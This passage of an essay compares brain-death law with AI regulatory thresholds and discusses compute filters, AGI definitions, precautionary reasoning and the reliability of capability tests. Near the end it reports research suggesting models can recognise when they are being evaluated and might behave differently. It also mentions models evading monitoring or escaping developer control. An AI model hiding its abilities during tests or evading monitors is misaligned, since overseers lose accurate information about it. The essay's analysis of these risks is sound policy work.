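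Brody described the living and the dead as sets with a gap between them, and accepted that some patients don't fully belong to either. A simpler answer is to reserve the word "dead" for the end of the process, when the heart has stopped, and legally permit organ removal at an earlier stage with a different name. This avoids saying that a patient is neither fully alive nor fully dead, but surgeons would then be removing organs from people who are legally alive.

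The single line hasn't prevented confusion either. Halevy and Brody cited research by Stuart Youngner that found considerable confusion about brain death among health professionals who work on transplants. The need for one civil status is a good reason to have one date on the death certificate, but a weaker reason to make every medical decision wait for that date.

### One line, openly fictional

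Seema Shah, Robert Truog and Franklin Miller defend most of what doctors now do, but not the claim that brain death is the same as biological death. They consider it a legal fiction, much like the rule that a corporation is a person.

Shah, Truog and Miller (2011), in *Death and legal fictions*, found two fictions in current practice. One is brain death. The other applies to patients whom doctors declare dead shortly after circulation stops, when it might still be possible to restart it. They considered the practices behind both largely ethical, but thought they still didn't fit the law.

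In *Changing the Conversation About Brain Death*, Truog and Miller compare "legally dead" with "legally blind". Many people who are legally blind can see a little. The law needs a cutoff so that officials can decide who qualifies for benefits, and nobody thinks the cutoff marks where sight ends.

In *Piercing the Veil*, Shah (2015) accepted the fiction for some purposes, such as deciding when to permit the withdrawal of treatment. But she argued that judges and legislators should sometimes refuse to apply it in four kinds of case: when there are religious or moral objections, when an insurer has to decide whether to pay for extended care, when a brain-dead woman is pregnant, and when researchers want to experiment on brain-dead people.

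Research on brain-dead people shows why the purpose matters. Shah (2013) asked in a blog post whether it should follow the rules for research on cadavers. If brain-dead people simply are cadavers, those rules apply. But if the law treats them as dead only so that doctors can stop treatment and surgeons can take organs, somebody still has to decide which rules research should follow. With these exceptions, Shah's single line starts to resemble Dworkin's many lines, the main difference being that she keeps a default.

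Critics say the fiction is deceptive and undemocratic. Nobody is misled when the law treats a corporation as a person, but a family whose doctor says "she has died" will take this as a fact about her, and may agree to donation because of it. *Can we handle the truth*, an earlier statement of the legal fictions argument, acknowledges that the debate among specialists has not informed the public. In *Rethinking Brain Death as a Legal Fiction* (2018), Shah answers that the approach is justifiable only if the law is open about the fiction.

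The legal fiction of brain death might not survive being openly acknowledged. Legal blindness works equally well when everyone knows that officials chose the number, because the number is used to sort applications. The definition of brain death is also meant to reassure people that surgeons aren't killing donors, and "we have agreed to treat him as dead" is much less reassuring than "he is dead". A fiction that depends on belief may last only while few people examine it. It is hard to guess how many families would refuse donation if doctors explained the fiction to them.

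Compute thresholds are more like legal blindness than brain death. Hardly anyone thinks a model suddenly becomes dangerous at its 10^26th operation, so a critic who shows that the number is arbitrary reveals nothing new. A legal finding that a model "is AGI" would be more like brain death, because investors, voters and users would take it as a statement about what the model really is.

### Against a single AGI trigger

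*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field should pursue several specific goals instead of one contested one. The paper is about research, but some of the problems it describes would also affect a statute. People who share a word may wrongly assume they share a goal. A definition can look purely technical while settling a question of values, as OpenAI's does when it measures AGI by economically valuable work. Researchers can also use a system's supposed generality to postpone decisions about what it is for, which the paper calls "generality debt".

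Similarly, a legislature that used AGI as its only trigger could pass the law without deciding whether it was worried about weapons, unemployment or loss of control. A judge would then have to work that out after a company had broken the law. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that disagreement over a concept, such as privacy, can be healthy because argument lets the concept adapt to new conditions. But researchers can leave a disagreement open more easily than a judge who has to decide a case soon.

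*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives an idea of how far the rulings might differ. It takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against six approaches using evidence from 2024 and 2025:

| Approach | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | AGI |
| Levels of capability | Not AGI |
| Psychological tests | Not AGI |
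| Efficiency at learning new skills | Not AGI |
| Economic substitution | Undecided without evidence that AI is replacing workers |
| Rejection of the question | No verdict |

The exact tally doesn't matter much, because the paper's sole author chose and scored the approaches, and AI models have improved a great deal since. The disagreement among the approaches is more lasting. Better models might eventually satisfy all of them, but a law also has to work while models satisfy only some, because someone will sue during those years.

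### Compute as a first filter

A training compute threshold is easier to defend as a policy choice than as a measure of danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended it this way in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, though it is easy to measure early and to verify. They wanted regulators to use it as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and thought it should not determine by itself which safeguards a model needs.

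Doctors test for brain death only in patients who are in a deep coma, can't breathe without a ventilator, and have a known, severe brain injury. These conditions are accepted as a filter for choosing whom to test, so they don't need to match the definition of death. Likewise, Bernat and colleagues' strict rule about criteria doesn't count against compute when compute is used only to decide which models to test.

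False alarms are tolerable in a filter, such as the EU's rebuttable threshold, because the closer examination will clear a harmless model. Misses are worse because a dangerous model below the threshold never gets the examination that would reveal the mistake. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, which makes misses hard to predict. The natural remedy is a second way to bring models into the category, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold.

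### One model, four decisions

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The model is excellent at finding and exploiting software flaws, but it gives novices little help with biology. It does as well as an educated adult in most other areas, except that it can't store new memories from one day to the next. A legislature has written four rules, each with its own threshold.

| Decision | Threshold | Result |
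|---|---|---|
| Must the company notify the regulator? | More than 10^26 training operations | Yes |
| Must it protect the weights against skilled thieves? | The model could break into well-defended networks if someone removed its safeguards | Yes |
| May it release the model? | With safeguards in place, the model gives attackers no substantial help | Yes, on its own servers, if the safeguards pass testing; no, as a download |
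| May it let the model run its research computers unsupervised? | Testers have shown that the model can't get around the monitoring | Not until they have |

Each rule has a reason that the legislature can state and a critic can challenge. The notification threshold is crude because notifying takes little effort. The security rule is based on the model without its safeguards, because a thief would remove them. The last rule puts the burden of proof on the company because a mistake could be hard to reverse. If the 10^26 figure turns out to be too high, the legislature can lower it without changing the other three rules.

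Suppose one rule replaces all four, and every duty begins when a model becomes AGI, meaning that it matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues. The model fails on memory, so the company doesn't have to notify anyone or protect the weights, although a thief could use them to attack a hospital network. A year later, its engineers give the model a working memory. All the duties then begin at the same time, even though the model is no better at hacking than before.

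A lower AGI threshold would cover the model sooner. It would also cover a mediocre general assistant that is of no use to an attacker, and that assistant's developer would have to pay for the same security.

Four rules are harder to administer than one, because regulators need four sets of tests and companies can dispute the wording of each rule. A list of separate abilities could also miss a danger from their combination. A model that was only fairly good at persuasion, programming and long-term planning might fall below every individual threshold and still be able to escape its developer's control. That is the best argument for keeping some measure of generality in the law, but it should be one more threshold, with loss of control as its stated reason.

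## The case for caution when the concept is unsettled

A legislature that writes four rules for AI can set each threshold wherever it has a good reason to. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought lawmakers had no such freedom in defining death, because a statute cannot change whether a patient is alive. Lawmakers who move the line can be wrong, and they may never find out. He argued that if nobody knows where life ends, the law should assume that patients whose status is in doubt are alive.

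### Jonas against the Harvard committee

Jonas made his objection at a conference on medical experiments in September 1968, a month after the Harvard report came out. Palmieri writes in *Treating the Body as a Thing* that Henry Beecher, the committee's chairman, was in the audience. Jonas had heavily annotated an earlier speech in which Beecher said that society "can ill afford to discard the tissues and organs of hopelessly unconscious patients".

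Jonas held that there were real grounds for suspecting that a ventilated body without brain function was still living, though he did not claim that it certainly was. The New Atlantis' *What and When Is Death?* calls his position "principled agnosticism". He held that "a definition cannot substitute for knowledge", so he wanted doctors "to lean over backward toward the side of possible life". One of his grounds was that the Harvard view revived the old division between soul and body, with the brain in the soul's place, whereas he thought the whole living body belonged to the person.

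Jonas thought doctors should turn off the ventilator rather than keep such patients on it indefinitely. He saw no justification for prolonging the life of a body without a functioning brain, and doctors would not need to settle the definition of death before turning the machine off. Currie notes in *The redefinition of death* that Jonas made this point in both of his essays on the subject. He objected to declaring the patient dead, leaving the ventilator on to keep the organs fresh, and then operating, because if the declaration was mistaken, the surgeon would be cutting up a living person.

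### What waiting costs

Beecher argued that refusing to change the definition of death was itself close to unethical, because curable patients would be "sacrificed to the hopelessly damaged and unconscious", who were using up beds and money.

The point about beds was a stronger reply to Jonas in 1968 than it is now, because doctors then had no accepted way to disconnect a living patient. Today the family usually has a say in whether to continue treating a living patient, but a declaration of brain death generally takes that choice away. Under Jonas's rule, some families would choose to continue, and hospitals would treat more patients who had no prospect of waking up.

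The harm from losing donor organs is much larger. The New Atlantis reports that about 8,000 deceased donors provided over 28,000 organs in the United States in 2007, and that doctors had declared roughly 90 percent of those donors dead by brain criteria. Jonas's rule would have barred the usual procedure for about 7,200 people. Some of them could have donated after their hearts stopped, but organs deteriorate without blood flow. The rule could plausibly have led to thousands of deaths a year.

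Jonas answered that medical progress is "an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment". He thought society could survive slower progress against disease, however terrible for the sick, but would be in danger if it gave up the values that protect helpless patients. His argument is easier to accept about the experimental heart transplants of 1968 than about heart transplants today, which surgeons perform every day.

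Other defenders of brain death deny that there is enough doubt to justify the drawbacks of caution. They argue that a body without a working brain has stopped being an integrated organism. The neurologist Alan Shewmon later weakened this argument by collecting cases of brain-dead patients whose bodies survived for months or years.

Doubt about whether brain death really is death matters when deciding whether doctors should treat it as death. Clinton describes an argument by Roelofs that only the second question needs an answer. But the right answer to it depends partly on how likely we are to be wrong about the first, and on what happens if we are, since a patient treated as dead may still be alive.

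### The bishops' line

The National Catholic Bioethics Center and the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops used a similar principle for a different purpose. In a joint submission (NCBC and USCCB, 2023), they urged the committee then drafting a revision of the UDDA to keep the phrase "all functions of the entire brain". One of the committee's options was to replace that phrase with permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and permanent loss of brainstem reflexes. The two organizations called this "partial brain death" and warned that it would make some people legally dead who were not biologically dead.

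Catholic teaching allows surgeons to take vital organs only when there is "moral certitude" that the donor is dead. Moral certitude traditionally means the absence of reasonable doubt rather than absolute proof. The submission quoted Pope Benedict XVI, who said in 2008 that where there is no certainty "the principle of precaution must prevail". It also gave the practical reason that a looser standard might deter people from becoming donors.

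So the bishops defended the standard that Jonas had attacked. They could do this because John Paul II had said in 2000 that the complete and irreversible loss of all brain activity, "if rigorously applied", did not seem to conflict with a sound understanding of the human person. Under a rule of caution, where a person draws the line depends on which doubts they think are still reasonable, and the bishops had fewer than Jonas.

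They did doubt the tests. The submission pointed out that the neurologists' guidelines don't check whether the hypothalamus still controls hormones, and asked doctors to make the tests meet the legal standard rather than have the standard lowered to match. That position is coherent, but it leaves a problem until the tests change. If surgeons need moral certitude, and the current tests can miss a working part of the brain, the precautionary principle seems to require them to stop taking organs from donors who haven't had a hormone test, which the submission didn't ask for.

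### When a company can't rule it out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, without having decided that the model needed them. The worry was that the model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company's policy required these safeguards both when a model reached a capability threshold and when the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

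Anthropic had made that determination for its previous model. But Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, and Anthropic wrote in the accompanying report that it "could not rule out the need" for the higher standard.

The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor a conversation and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them out with that limit in place, and someone might notice.

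The classifiers used extra computation and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. But Anthropic could still sell Opus 4, and it could remove the safeguards later if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. Unnecessary caution would therefore have done fairly little harm and been mostly reversible, unlike declaring a living patient dead.

The weakness of this approach is that Anthropic decided for itself how far below the threshold was far enough. It has since rewritten its policy, and the California and New York laws leave large developers to set their own capability thresholds. The closest equivalent in current law is the EU's rebuttable compute threshold, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the developer has to show only that its model is behind the leading ones, and such a model could still help someone make a weapon.

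### Banning what nobody can control

Some people think safeguards are not enough for superintelligence. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others have called for prohibiting it until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Their call is quoted in a March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), which would halt the construction of AI data centers.

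Like Jonas, the signatories would require those who want to proceed to resolve the doubt first. Several employees of AI companies also support a ban, including an OpenAI safety researcher who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

A ban needs a definition that someone can apply before the harm occurs. A statute prohibiting "any AI system that causes human extinction" could not be enforced, because no one would be alive to enforce it once a system met the definition. Changing "causes" to "could cause" helps less than it seems to, because a company can deny that its system could do such a thing, and a regulator has nothing to measure. The ban that Sanders and Casar proposed has some of this problem. Part of their definition covers systems capable of planning and carrying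 out the disempowerment of humanity, and no one can safely run the experiment that would settle whether a system has that ability.

Nuclear rules avoid this problem by covering the materials used to make bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", meaning roughly the amount at which inspectors can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This threshold is also based on what can't be ruled out, but inspectors can check it by weighing the material.

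Sanders and Casar tried something similar. The full text of their bill, which they unveiled on September 23, 2026, also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of these traits, which a regulator could at least test for: the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

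These traits may appear much too early, though. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the bill defines a precursor as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six examples. The bill prohibits people from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said when announcing the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description it would outlaw existing products.

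Perhaps the sponsors want that, since they also propose to pause advanced AI development. But the pause would be temporary, while the ban would be permanent. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Beecher's objection to Jonas applies here too, because if the ban delayed those breakthroughs, some patients would die waiting for them.

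### How sure is sure enough?

Decision theory offers a simple rule for acting under this kind of doubt. Let *p* be the probability that the line has been crossed, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *M* the cost of a miss. Treating the line as crossed has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it is a mistake only if the line has not been crossed. Treating it as uncrossed has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. The first cost is lower whenever

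*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. The worse a miss is compared with a false alarm, the less evidence anyone needs before acting. Here are three examples with invented costs, each comparing action with doing nothing:

| Decision | Line | *F* | *M* | Treat as crossed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove organs | The patient is dead | 990 | 10 | 99% |
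| Add safeguards | The model can help make weapons | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Ban the model | The model can help make weapons | 330 | 990 | 25% |

Suppose testers think there is a 5 percent chance that a model can help people make weapons. On these figures, the developer should add safeguards but the government should not ban the model, because the danger is the same in both cases but an unnecessary ban does far more harm than unnecessary safeguards. So Anthropic could sensibly treat Opus 4 as dangerous without believing that the model was probably dangerous.

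The first two rows also show why nobody can simply copy medicine's caution into AI law. A cautious doctor refuses to declare that the patient has crossed the line, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes minimizing false positives as the chief ethical norm for validating the tests. A cautious AI regulator would instead declare the line crossed early and accept many false positives. A regulator who borrowed the doctors' standard and waited until 99 percent sure that a model was dangerous would be doing the opposite of what the doctors intended.

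This reversal comes partly from how people describe the line. Death is an absence of function and danger is the presence of an ability, so in both cases the cautious person is slow to conclude that something is absent. But the legal effects differ, because a cautious doctor leaves the patient's legal status unchanged, while a cautious AI regulator imposes new duties on a company before anyone has shown that its model is harmful.

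Putting numbers on the harms can also produce conclusions that few people would accept. In the first row, *M* is only 10, which is about right if waiting only wastes a few days of intensive care. If *M* also includes the lives of people who need the organs, it might be 330, and the threshold falls to 75 percent. Surgeons could then operate on people who had almost a one-in-four chance of being alive. Jonas would have refused to do this calculation. He wrote that "utter helplessness demands utter protection". In the formula, this amounts to making *F* so large that no realistic probability is high enough.

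The same thing can happen in the other direction with superintelligence. If a miss means human extinction and *M* is a billion times *F*, the rule requires action at any probability above about one in a billion. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small for a new AI system, so the rule would require action against almost every system that anyone was worried about. It is more useful when people can at least roughly compare the harm from each mistake.

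It also needs a value for *p*, which is harder to supply when the concept is unsettled. A controlled trial could change anyone's estimate of whether Opus 4 can help a novice make a weapon, but people who agree on what a brain scan shows still disagree about whether a person without brain function is dead. Those who think no biological fact makes one moment the moment of death would say there is no probability to estimate. Jonas's rule makes sense only if there is a fact we might be getting wrong.

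Criminal law limits how far legislators can take the cautious approach with AI. It seems fair to make a company pay for safeguards because of a 5 percent risk, but not to imprison someone because of one. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a prosecutor would presumably have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system had one of the listed traits. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the trait was leading to superintelligence, because the definition requires only that it could do so.

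## Do the tests show what the law says?

To apply the rule for acting under doubt, we have to estimate from tests how likely it is that a patient is dead or a model is dangerous. Each of the three positions requires something different from those tests. Capron and Kass needed tests that match the legal standard, because otherwise doctors would change the standard whenever they changed a test. Halevy and Brody were content for surgeons to go by the tests alone. Jonas would have wanted to know how often the tests might lead doctors to pronounce a living person dead.

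### The American examination

Four medical societies issued the current American guideline in October 2023, replacing separate ones for adults and children. The American Academy of Neurology's *New Guidance Issued on the Determination of Brain Death* (2023) explains that the panel relied on expert consensus because it lacked high-quality evidence. Some of the guideline's exact numbers are therefore conventions that reasonable doctors could have set a little differently.

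Guideline Central's *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* (2023) lists the recommendations, which come to roughly five steps:

1. Doctors identify what injured the brain. It must be a catastrophic injury of a kind that can cause brain death, and a scan should show matching damage. Without a known cause they must not go on, even if the patient is in a coma, has no reflexes and isn't breathing.
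2. They wait until there is no chance of recovery. After an injury from lack of oxygen, this takes at least 24 hours in anyone aged two or over.
3. They rule out confounders, which are other conditions that can imitate brain death. The patient's temperature must be at least 36°C, and an adult's systolic blood pressure at least 100. Sedatives must have worn off. Doctors also check that a paralyzing drug isn't what keeps the patient still.
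4. They examine the patient, who must not respond to sights, sounds, touch or pain, except with reflexes from the spinal cord. The pupils must not react to light, and there must be no blinking, gagging or coughing.
5. They test whether the patient can breathe.

The fifth step, the apnea test, has the most exact numbers. Doctors start with the carbon dioxide in the patient's arteries at its normal pressure of 35 to 45 millimeters of mercury (mmHg). They give pure oxygen for at least 10 minutes, stop the ventilator's breaths, and take a blood sample 8 to 10 minutes later. The result is consistent with brain death if the patient hasn't breathed, the carbon dioxide has risen by at least 20 mmHg to at least 60 mmHg, and the blood's pH has fallen below 7.30.

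A patient whose blood carbon dioxide starts at 44 mmHg and reaches 62 without a breath hasn't met the standard, because the level has risen by 18 and must rise by at least 20. The doctors would continue or repeat the test. If the patient takes a single breath, they must stop, because someone who breathes is not brain dead.

The official time of death is when the laboratory reports blood results that meet these conditions. Nobody thinks the patient dies at that moment. Even people who believe death is a biological fact have to accept a convention for the time on the certificate.

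If doctors can't safely complete part of the examination, the guideline says they may use a scan of blood flow to the brain. It now advises against EEGs, even as a backup. The Harvard committee had recommended an EEG as confirmation, and the Nevada Supreme Court gave weight to that recommendation in the Hailu case.

### The function the tests skip

None of these steps checks the hypothalamus. It produces vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. People without vasopressin pass large amounts of dilute urine, a condition called diabetes insipidus. If a brain-dead patient doesn't develop it, the hypothalamus is probably still working.

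Bernat reports that up to half of patients who meet the Academy's criteria keep enough brain function to prevent diabetes insipidus. *Brain Death and Management of Potential Organ Donor*, a review from India, puts the rate of diabetes insipidus at about 80 percent of brain-dead patients, which would leave about one in five without it. The count is complicated by vasopressin, which doctors sometimes give to support blood pressure and which hides the condition. But even one in five is too many to treat as a rare exception to a law that requires the loss of "all functions of the entire brain".

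The 2023 guideline explicitly allows doctors to declare a patient brain dead "despite evidence of neuroendocrine function", which is the brain's control of hormones. So a doctor can find and record a working brain function and still declare that all brain functions have stopped.

Defenders of the tests rely on the UDDA drafters' distinction between functions and stray cell activity. As Bernat explains it, a function is something a doctor can detect by examining the patient, such as breathing or a reflex. The distinction is a good answer to the objection that an EEG still shows a few scattered signals.

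This answer works poorly for the hypothalamus. A nurse can observe its activity by measuring the patient's urine, and Bernat himself calls this a preserved brain function. He suggests that the hypothalamus survives because some of its blood comes from outside the skull, where the pressure is lower, but that doesn't explain why the law should ignore it.

The Academy's ethics committee held that this function is inconsequential. That view has some merit, since retaining water is not a sign that a patient is conscious, but the statute contains no exception for inconsequential functions. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes state laws as concerned with the brain functions that the body needs to work as an integrated whole. On that reading, the hypothalamus should matter more than most of what doctors test, because controlling the body's water is a much better example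 of integration than a pupil shrinking in bright light.

So the tests don't show what American law requires. That is a serious problem for anyone who agrees with Capron and Kass, because doctors have in effect narrowed a standard that a legislature chose. It matters less to people who see the line as a policy choice, because legislators can rewrite the statute to match the tests. The British standard mostly avoids the problem because it never required the loss of every brain function.

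### Hearts that did not stop

A test can match the legal criterion perfectly and still mislead if the criterion doesn't match the concept it is meant to capture. The President's Commission argued that the brain integrates the body, and this argument drew some support from how soon brain-dead patients' hearts stopped.

The neurologist Alan Shewmon checked this in *Chronic "Brain Death"* (1998). He searched more than 12,200 sources for patients whose bodies had survived at least a week after a diagnosis of brain death, and found about 175. Of the 56 whose reports had enough detail to analyze, about half survived more than a month, nearly a third more than two months, and four more than a year. The longest survivor had lasted more than 14 years.

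Younger patients tended to survive longer, as did those whose original injury was confined to the brain. Their blood pressure was often unstable at first but settled, and some went home on ventilators. Shewmon concluded that early heart failure came mainly from damage elsewhere in the body and the shock of the original injury. He wrote that if brain death was death, there had to be a better reason than the loss of bodily integration.

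Eelco Wijdicks and James Bernat questioned the diagnoses in a letter to the journal. Shewmon had accepted a case if the report described standard criteria or if doctors had formally declared brain death, so he was relying on other people's examinations, some of them decades old. Their doubt is fair for the series as a whole, but it doesn't explain the most famous case. That patient contracted meningitis at age four and survived for about 20 years, and the autopsy found no recognizable brain tissue.

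The series also can't show how common long survival is. Shewmon looked for survivors, and most brain-dead patients have no chance to survive long because doctors turn off the ventilator or surgeons remove the organs. But a few well-documented cases of long survival are enough to refute the claim that a body without a working brain must soon fail.

They aren't enough to refute brain death. Bernat replies that machines can keep many parts of an organism alive after the organism as a whole has stopped functioning. The President's Council on Bioethics, a later advisory body, largely accepted Shewmon's point in 2008 and proposed a different reason for treating these patients as dead: they had lost the drive to breathe and all openness to the world around them. The bedside tests stayed much the same while the theory behind them changed, which suggests doctors trusted the tests more than any particular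 account of what they were testing for.

### The same patient in another hospital

Wijdicks surveyed adult brain death criteria in 80 countries in *Brain Death Worldwide* (2002). Seventy had guidelines, and all required coma, absent brainstem reflexes and the exclusion of confounders. The guidelines differed on much else. Half required more than one doctor, and 40 percent required an additional laboratory test. Only 59 percent of the countries surveyed recommended an apnea test with a target for carbon dioxide.

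The carbon dioxide targets differ too. *Guidelines for the assessment and acceptance of potential brain-dead organ donors*, which reflects practice around 2016, gives at least 60 mmHg for the United States and Canada, 55 for Brazil and 50 for Britain. South Korea also uses 50, according to *Optimal duration of the apnea test for determining brain death*. Suppose a patient would take a breath once carbon dioxide reached 56. A Korean doctor who stopped at 50 would record no breathing, while an American doctor who continued toward 60 would see the patient breathe. Such patients may be extremely rare, but a lower target is less cautious because it can miss them.

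Some countries also set a target for the blood's acidity. *The effect of incorporating an arterial pH target during apnea test* reported in 2021 that Canada, Australia and New Zealand had one and the United States did not. The American guideline added one in 2023.

Hospitals within the United States also differ. David Greer and colleagues reviewed 492 hospital policies in *Variability of Brain Death Policies in the United States* (2016) and found that only about a third required the examining doctor to have expertise in neurology or neurosurgery. In *Practice Variability in Brain Death Determination* (2013), Claire Shappell and colleagues reviewed the records of 226 brain-dead patients from 68 hospitals in the Midwest. Only 101 of the records fully documented the absence of brainstem reflexes, movement and breathing. Many of the other patients probably had a complete examination that a busy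 doctor didn't fully record, but nobody can confirm that from the charts.

Bernat calls these variations "frustratingly persistent". A good guideline doesn't help a patient whose hospital hasn't adopted it.

### Has anyone recovered?

In the Academy's 2010 guideline, Wijdicks and colleagues reported finding no published case of an adult recovering brain function after doctors correctly applied the 1995 criteria. That is an impressive record over 15 years, but not a conclusive one, because most patients are taken off the ventilator or have their organs removed for donation soon after the diagnosis, which leaves little time to observe a recovery.

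The next year, Adam Webb and Owen Samuels described a troubling case in *Reversible Brain Death After Cardiopulmonary Arrest and Induced Hypothermia* (2011). Doctors had restarted a 55-year-old man's heart and cooled his body to protect his brain. After they warmed him, his remaining reflexes disappeared over about a day. He met the criteria for brain death twice, six hours apart, and his family agreed to donate his organs. Twenty-four hours later, as he arrived in the operating room, he was coughing, breathing, and blinking when something touched his eyes, though the improvement did not last.

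Under the 2023 guideline, doctors should now wait at least 24 hours after rewarming a cold patient before they start testing. This might not have prevented the error, since the man lost his last reflexes at about that point. The guideline's general rule is to wait long enough to exclude any potential for recovery, but that would have helped only if his doctors had known how long to wait.

People still argue about Jahi McMath, a 13-year-old whom doctors in California declared brain dead in December 2013. Her family kept her on a ventilator until 2018. Shewmon examined videos of her and concluded that she had sometimes moved in response to requests. Other neurologists were not persuaded, and nobody repeated the full set of tests. If Shewmon was right, the tests correctly found no response in 2013, but doctors were wrong to conclude from them that she would never respond again.

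These cases don't give a reliable error rate. True recoveries seem to be very rare when doctors follow the guideline, but patients who keep some hypothalamic function are common. How often brain death tests are wrong therefore depends on whether "wrong" means that the patient might recover or that the patient doesn't meet the statute's wording.

### What a virology test can miss

Testers of AI models usually begin with a way someone could do great harm and work out which skills it requires. They give the model questions or tasks that involve those skills, and move on to more expensive tests if it does well. They too have to exclude confounders. A chatbot that refuses to answer questions about viruses may be able to answer them well, just as a patient heavily sedated with barbiturates may have a healthy brainstem. Careful testers therefore use a version of the model without its usual refusals,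 and give it tools and several attempts.

Biology shows how much the answer depends on the type of test. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Jasper Götting and colleagues, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists who could use the internet scored about 22 percent on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent and outscored 94 percent of the experts.

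When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it reported a small trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as high.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, then tested novices in a laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models while they attempted harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

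The models may still have helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models might have somewhat reduced the novices' chances or more than doubled them. If a law banned models that doubled a novice's success rate, this trial could not have shown whether these models were legal.

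The benchmark measured knowledge, the planning trial measured what people could write with help, and the laboratory trial measured what they could do. The last is what matters for a law about helping novices make weapons. But that trial took place in summer 2025, and companies had released stronger models by the time the results came out.

### Running out of hard questions

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months. A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer distinguish between them. For example, AI systems scored about 20 percent on a test of reproducing research results in 2024 and saturated it 15 months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

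METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has tried to use a scale without a natural maximum. It gives models software tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long it takes a person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. However, METR has a limited supply of long tasks.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, who works at METR, reported in March 2026 that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 could work for about 12 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). She explained that the set of tasks was nearly saturated. METR later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, and said this was near the top of what it could measure without new tasks.

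If a law had imposed duties on any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, a human working week, METR's test could not have shown whether Opus 4.6 met that threshold. The apnea test is easier for doctors to use because a blood gas machine doesn't become less accurate as patients get sicker.

Time horizons are also an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legislator who saw a model's horizon grow tenfold might badly misjudge how much the model had improved.

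METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one new task, models had to design an AI evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Scoring that task depends on human opinion, so it is slower and more debatable than checking whether a program runs. But a test limited to things a computer can check wouldn't measure a model's judgment, which matters a great deal if the fear is that AI will take over AI research.

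### Models that hold back

A test may also understate what a model can do because the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, examined techniques such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Most of them improved benchmark results by as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have. A tester who skips these techniques might clear a model that an enthusiast could make dangerous with a month's work.

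Tests can be even less reliable if a model can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that recognizes a test could behave differently during it, though it won't necessarily do so.

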